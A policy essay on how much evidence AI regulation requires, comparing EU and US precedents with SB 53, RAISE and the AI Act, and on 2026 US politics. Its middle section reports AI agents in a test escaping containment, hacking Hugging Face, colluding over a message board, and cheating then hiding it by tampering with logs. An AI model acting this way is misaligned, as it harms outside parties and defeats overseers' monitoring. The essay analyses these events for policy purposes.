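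The leading case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, which would make related medicines useless. Nobody had conclusive proof of this, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, withdrew the antibiotic's authorisation anyway in December 1998.

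The EU's Court of First Instance rejected Pfizer's suit. It held that the institutions could act before the reality and extent of the risk were fully proven, if the scientific data available at the time adequately supported their concern. They could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. They could depart from their committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The scientists could advise on how large the risk might be, but the political institutions had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

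The Pfizer and lead decisions both allow action on incomplete evidence but reject guesswork. Pfizer differs more sharply from the Benzene case. A European court would not have required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, and it might have accepted the Dow study and the theory that no exposure is safe as sufficient evidence. But it would still have required a proper scientific assessment of benzene, so OSHA's general policy might have failed there too. American law also varies more, because each agency's authority depends on the wording of its own statute, while the precautionary principle applies across much of EU law.

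### What sets off a duty under the AI laws

The new laws on advanced AI mostly avoid these disputes because their main duties apply without a finding that a model is dangerous. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

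The developer does the assessment and writes its own framework. California can fine it for breaking that framework, which gives voluntary triggers some legal force, but the maximum is $1 million per violation. If holding back a dangerous model would cost a developer billions, it could save far more by breaking its promise to do so than it would pay in fines. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

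SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Most kinds involve death or injury, but one requires only that a model deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes behaviour in a test designed to produce it, so a staged demonstration like the blackmail scenarios would not count, but similar deception during ordinary work could.

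New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar thresholds but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators dropped that provision in amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul. Illinois's SB 315 also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

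The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which generally also calls for outside evaluators.

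| What sets off the duty | Where it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, and in the two states also revenue | California, New York, EU | Safety frameworks in the states, notification and testing in the EU |
| The developer's own assessment | California, EU | Following its own framework in California, reducing the risks it finds in the EU |
| An outside evaluation | EU code of practice, which is voluntary | Independent evidence for the developer's risk assessment |
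| A safety incident | California, New York, EU | A report to the authorities |
| A finding by an authority | EU | Extra duties for a smaller model, required safeguards, restriction or recall |

Neither computing threshold depends on what a model can do. But Casper and colleagues think such a crude measure is good enough for a process rule, and a regulator can check it without a long argument about test conditions.

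### Whether cheaper duties need less proof

Lawmakers have often required less proof for cheaper duties, including in older laws. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the EPA could limit a fuel additive because it posed a danger, but it needed proof of actual harm before it began to set national air-quality standards. The D.C. Circuit thought this reasonable because the standards were much more disruptive. States had to meet them on a fixed timetable, even if that was expensive or the technology did not yet exist. The EPA also had to make a finding about an additive's likely replacement before banning it, but it was not clear that it needed one just to limit the additive.

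In the Benzene case, Stevens suggested that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests at exposures too low to justify a stricter limit. The results would show whether the limit was too lenient. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument for process rules, but Stevens assumed OSHA had already proved a significant risk at some higher exposure.

Congress has not consistently required stronger evidence for more disruptive measures. In 1977 it amended the Clean Air Act to let the EPA set national air standards, as well as limits on fuels and vehicles, for pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" people, so even the more disruptive of these measures no longer needed proof of actual harm.

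The AI laws follow the pattern for the least burdensome measures, since a duty to publish or report needs no proof of danger. They are much less clear about what evidence would justify more burdensome ones. SB 53 does not give officials a general power to stop a release, so it does not specify what evidence would justify stopping one. New York's legislators dropped their ban on releasing unreasonably risky models instead of stating how to prove the risk.

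The AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model or order its recall. Before the Commission can require new safeguards, its own evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Act does not repeat that condition for restriction or recall, which need only be necessary and appropriate. Courts would probably still demand more for a recall, because EU measures must be proportionate. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

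California's proposed shutdown power would raise the same problem in an emergency, when officials have little time to gather evidence. Congress refused to let the labour secretary close an imminently dangerous workplace on his own authority, and it allowed emergency limits on chemicals only under narrow conditions. When OSHA tried to impose an emergency limit on benzene in 1977, an appeals court blocked it two days before it was to take effect. A court could also block an order to shut down an AI model unless the law states what evidence is enough and whether the order stays in force while a court reviews it.

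## What moved American voters and lawmakers in 2026

Congress could settle many of these legal questions by passing a statute, but its members seldom take on a powerful industry unless voters seem to care. In 2026 Americans saw several kinds of evidence about dangerous AI within about six months, which makes the year a rough test of what persuades them. The test was uncontrolled, because the events came close together and no similar country experienced only some of them.

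| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Researchers publish results of AI attacks on simulated networks and software | Capability tests |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into the company Hugging Face during a test | A real event that hurt nobody |
| July | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies sign a letter about the pace of development | Expert judgement from insiders |
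| 26 August | Investigators publish technical reports on the break-in | Detailed findings about a real event |
| 7 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Insider testimony |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slower pace, and OpenAI's agrees | Testimony from people with a commercial interest |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | None, since it was a response |
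| 3 November | Midterm elections | None, but they show how people voted |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of test tasks from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could attack software. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* relays the company's account. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had put the models in an isolated environment, where they could install software only through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then identified Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of the test answers. In one instance,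 a model combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to find a way to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

The Berkeley researchers published results from ExploitGym in May. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), Simon Willison used their paper and other documents to reconstruct events. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers, said models had cheated on the test before, but only inside the test environment (Doan and Anderson, *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*). So the news in July was mainly that models had used a known capability outside a test.

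OpenAI's first account described the models as too intent on solving the test, but the reports of 26 August made the agents' behaviour look more deliberate. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Chris Painter, METR's president, described the events to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

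One event therefore included most of the steps from test to harm. The agents had the ability, used it against a real company without being asked, and got past its defences. But the share that attacked, 7% (700 of 10,000), cannot be used to predict how often agents will attack a company. These agents were in contact and influenced one another, so they are closer to one observation than to 10,000.

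### Rival readings of the break-in

Townhall (2026), a conservative site, reports that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blamed the incident chiefly on human failure, and Townhall agrees. In its summary, OpenAI's engineers disabled safeguards, noticed that a model was exploiting the flaw and let it continue. About 93% of the activity involved tasks that no AI model had solved before. Townhall adds that the 1,200 agents were really one model run 1,200 times.

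Most of this could be true without making the agents' behaviour less worrying. Disabling a cyber filter is not an instruction to hide cheating, and copies of one model can still cooperate. Human failure matters more when choosing a measure. Rules on how developers contain and monitor their models might have prevented this attack, but a ban on public release would not have, because the attack happened during an internal test.

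The rules that would have helped depend partly on what OpenAI's staff knew, and the accounts differ. According to Townhall's summary, engineers were watching the attack. OpenAI said its security team found the activity on its own, while Casey Newton's newsletter says the company failed to notice for several days. These accounts may describe different stages of the attack. If staff watched and did nothing, OpenAI needed a rule about when to stop a test, but if they could not see the attack, it needed better monitoring.

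Other critics point to weak defences. OpenAI later said that its agents had also reached credentials for four accounts on four services. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said "the front door was left open" in several of those cases, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. This makes the incident weaker evidence that AI can beat good security, though it is still evidence of danger to the many organisations whose security is no better.

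Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient to govern AI (Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*). His company was the one attacked, so he had no obvious reason to excuse OpenAI, but it also hosts other people's models and new rules might hurt it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law may already offer some remedies. He still wanted new legislation, partly because criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent, which is hard to find when an AI agent chooses the attack.

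Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the group wins, the ruling would support Delangue's view that the law already covers such attacks, but it would come only after an attack had happened.

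Some people think OpenAI exaggerated or even staged the incident to advertise its models. An analyst quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* thought both companies came out looking good, because OpenAI could show off a frightening capability while presenting itself as responsible. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* calls the accusation ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models and the police were involved. A stronger reply is that Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. The outside investigation also makes it very unlikely that the attack was invented. A company can still benefit from a true story, so its dramatic descriptions deserve more suspicion than facts that outsiders have checked.

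Mowshowitz replies more broadly to the charge that AI companies gain from alarm. He argues that companies trying to spread fear of extinction would not discourage their own employees from talking about it. His argument counts against the claim that companies want to frighten people as much as possible, but a company could still want some alarm and prefer to choose the wording itself.

### The resignation

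In July, AI company employees signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* lists the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the signatories. Coxon, who was much less prominent, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 7 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

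Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the post had 159 million views by 10 September. Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger's post received 41 million views.

The public response went well beyond social media. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, visits to the Wikipedia page on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey who had already introduced AI bills, said two parents had approached him about AI at his daughter's hockey game. However, an executive coach spoke to a dozen or so chief executives that week, and none took the threat to humanity seriously.

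The resignation gave little new evidence to an official who already followed the subject. It showed that someone with inside knowledge was worried enough to leave, but she could already have known that many of his colleagues were worried. Hubinger had posted similar warnings for years. She could not learn from either man's statement how likely a catastrophe was or whether a pause would prevent one. The METR report was far more informative because it described what particular agents had done.

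### Public opinion before and after

Polls suggest that most Americans already wanted slower AI development in 2023. That July, YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, and found that 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up (Axios, *Exclusive poll*). In September 2026, a poll by The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

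The 72% and 64% figures come from different questions, so the apparent fall doesn't show that people became less worried. In the first, people said what they would prefer, and in the second they judged the present speed. Someone content with the present speed might still choose "slow down" over "speed up". The comparison suggests that the events of 2026 did not create the majority for caution.

Fear of extinction was also common in 2023, when three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In September 2026, the Democratic pollster David Shor reported that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. These questions differ too, but neither pair of polls shows signs of a large shift in opinion.

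Opinion may have become more partisan. By September 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. President Trump had by then opposed a slowdown, partly because he feared China would gain an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. Differences in question wording could also explain part of the gap.

### How much people cared

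Shor's data show a much clearer change in salience. After Coxon resigned, Shor reported that the salience of AI had increased as much in the past week as in the previous year. Unless salience also fell at some point in that year, the spring test results, the July letter, the break-in and the August reports together raised it no more than that one week did.

Even after this jump, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. Support for government action on AI was much broader than interest in whether it happened. Shor found large majorities in both parties for immediate action, even after his survey had reminded people about competition with China.

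The resignation mainly made people pay attention to a view that many already held, as Elmore would have expected. This pattern fits less well with the idea that people need to see a disaster, since nobody died and the event that drew the most attention was a former employee's post.

### Why this resignation and not another

Others had left AI companies over safety before Coxon. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril". Neither attracted as much attention as Coxon, so an insider's resignation was not enough by itself to draw that attention.

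A resignation may still persuade people more than a signature on a letter. The July letter had over 1,000 signatories, many much more senior than Coxon, and it appeared after the break-in. But people can sign a letter and keep their jobs, while Coxon had given up a job at a company worth $965 billion that was preparing to go public. Newton notes that AI companies are flawed messengers because people can accuse them of marketing, shifting blame or trying to shape regulation. Those accusations are harder to make against an employee who leaves.

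Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry suggested that nonprofits concerned about AI had worked with Coxon to win favourable rules. Coxon said that he had consulted others who had left AI companies, but that the decision was his own and nobody could have manufactured the response. Even if campaigners helped spread his post, they had been spreading similar warnings for years, so their help would not explain why this one succeeded.

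Hubinger's experience shows how much the timing mattered. In a 2022 talk he guessed that a model that thought it could kill us would do so, and few people outside the field noticed. In 2026 he gave much the same warning to tens of millions of people. But he was also responding to a post that had already spread widely, and Anthropic had become a far more important company.

Incidents had accumulated over the summer, and the Wall Street Journal's reporters also mention growing anger over surveillance cameras, data centres and feared job losses. Any of these could have made people more willing to listen in September than in February. The film-maker Daniel Roher released a documentary on the risks of AI in March, but it had less impact than he expected. After Coxon's post, Roher's friends and family began calling him to ask how worried they should be.

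The existing data count against the idea that any insider who quits will persuade the public, and against the idea that the break-in alone was enough. They can't separate the effect of the incidents from that of existing anger, because both grew during the same months. They also can't separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of Hubinger's support and the television interviews that followed within days. Luck may also explain a good deal, since a post can spread because other posts about it spread.

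A more detailed survey of the same people before and after 7 September could have tested two of the explanations. If anger about data centres prepared people for Coxon's message, salience should have risen most where developers planned to build them. If the incidents prepared people, salience should have risen most among those who already knew about the break-in. Pollsters could still plan such a survey for the next incident.

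### The November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and some of that day's winners had campaigned hard against data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) names the new Democratic governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia among them. But polls gave very different impressions of how much AI affected the result.

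| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, late September | Whether support for stricter AI guardrails would make a candidate more attractive | Nearly three-quarters said yes |
| NBC exit poll, November | Importance of AI and data centres in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| New York Times/Siena, before the election | The voter's single most important issue | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |

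WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports the Quinnipiac result. Nazzaro and Frazin give the NBC figures in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, and Transformer's *Was this the AI election?* (2026) gives the Siena result. All three can be right, because a voter may call prices, health care, corruption and data centres major factors but can name only one as the most important. Asking about a single issue also reminds people of it, which probably raised the NBC figure.

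A voter who had always intended to support the Democrat could sincerely answer "major factor", so that answer does not establish that AI changed anyone's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, and that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

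*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults, conducted by the survey researchers who wrote the article. People who opposed data centres preferred Democratic House candidates to Republican ones by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the influence could run the other way, since people who had already turned against Trump may then have turned against the data centres he was promoting.

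Individual races have the same problem. In southern New Jersey, the Republican congressman Jeff Van Drew won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026, after supporting a data centre that many residents hated. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* says the two are easy to connect. But Democrats also won their biggest congressional landslide in half a century, so some of the 20-point swing would have happened anyway. A fair estimate of the data centre's effect would compare his district with similar ones that had no data centre. In Texas, the Republican governor promised to stop issuing permits for data centres but still lost to an opponent who wanted a moratorium.

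Democrats did not have a clear advantage on AI overall. In a mid-September poll, voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, a gap within the margin of error (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). AI was the only issue in that poll on which Republicans led. In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI.

### What people voted against

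Voters approved some costly measures directly. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local ballot measures in ten states on restricting data centres, only one of which failed. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to rules on zoning and approval. The 40 victories are therefore not independent signs of national opinion, but the measures can stop projects.

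These votes are weak evidence that Americans would support a costly measure against an extrapolated risk. When asked about their opposition, 28% of respondents in the August survey mentioned harm to the environment, 15% mentioned their quality of life and 10% mentioned utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. People can observe generator noise and higher electricity bills for themselves, and they can vote to keep these problems out of their town without believing the results of a capability test.

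Still, the two issues are connected. CBS found that people who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. A data centre also gives people who dislike AI something to vote against. Limits on data centres could slow AI development if enough places adopted them, but developers can move to another state or country, and the limits do not make models safer.

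### What lawmakers had done by December

Lawmakers made more use of the break-in than the public did. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into it three days after Coxon's post, and it was the main example at the hearing he chaired on 30 September. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." A resignation can make an official look at a problem, but the break-in provided the documents, dates and people to question that an investigation needs.

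Arguments had already persuaded a few lawmakers. According to Mowshowitz, Representative Greg Casar began to take the risk of extinction seriously after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written by Nate Soares. In September, Casar and Bernie Sanders announced their bill to ban superintelligence. After the resignation, other members quickly began to take the risk seriously too. Soares said that a meeting he had arranged with one representative grew to about six as others stopped in to ask how much time was left.

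The fastest formal response was the accord of 29 September, three weeks after the resignation. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord resembles a set of process rules, but it is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. It let an administration that opposed slowing AI respond to public concern while placing few demands on anyone who signed.

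Congress had passed none of the main bills on dangerous models by the start of December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the proposals, which differ greatly in the evidence they would require before the government could act.

| Proposal | Main measure | What would set it off |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | For an emergency order, a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
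| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI | Listed capabilities for the ban, nothing further for the pause |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A duty to be able to shut systems down, plus government shutdown orders | For an order, certain catastrophic incidents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability for hacking by AI agents | An attack |

The first two would let the government act before anyone is hurt, but the costly part of the last two mostly comes after an incident. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed an emergency power in June, before the break-in, so they did not need a warning shot. California and New York had also passed their transparency and incident-reporting laws before the summer. These examples suggest that legislators can be persuaded without a visible event, at least to support process rules or powers that the government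 may never use.

Lawmakers still disagree over details despite the attention AI has received since the summer. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more disclosure and to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

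Congress had gone further on data centres than on dangerous models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permits and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The bill still had to go through amendments and a final vote. Voters also seemed to care more about data centres than about dangerous models.

The new Congress will have 56 Democrats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. For an override, at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat.
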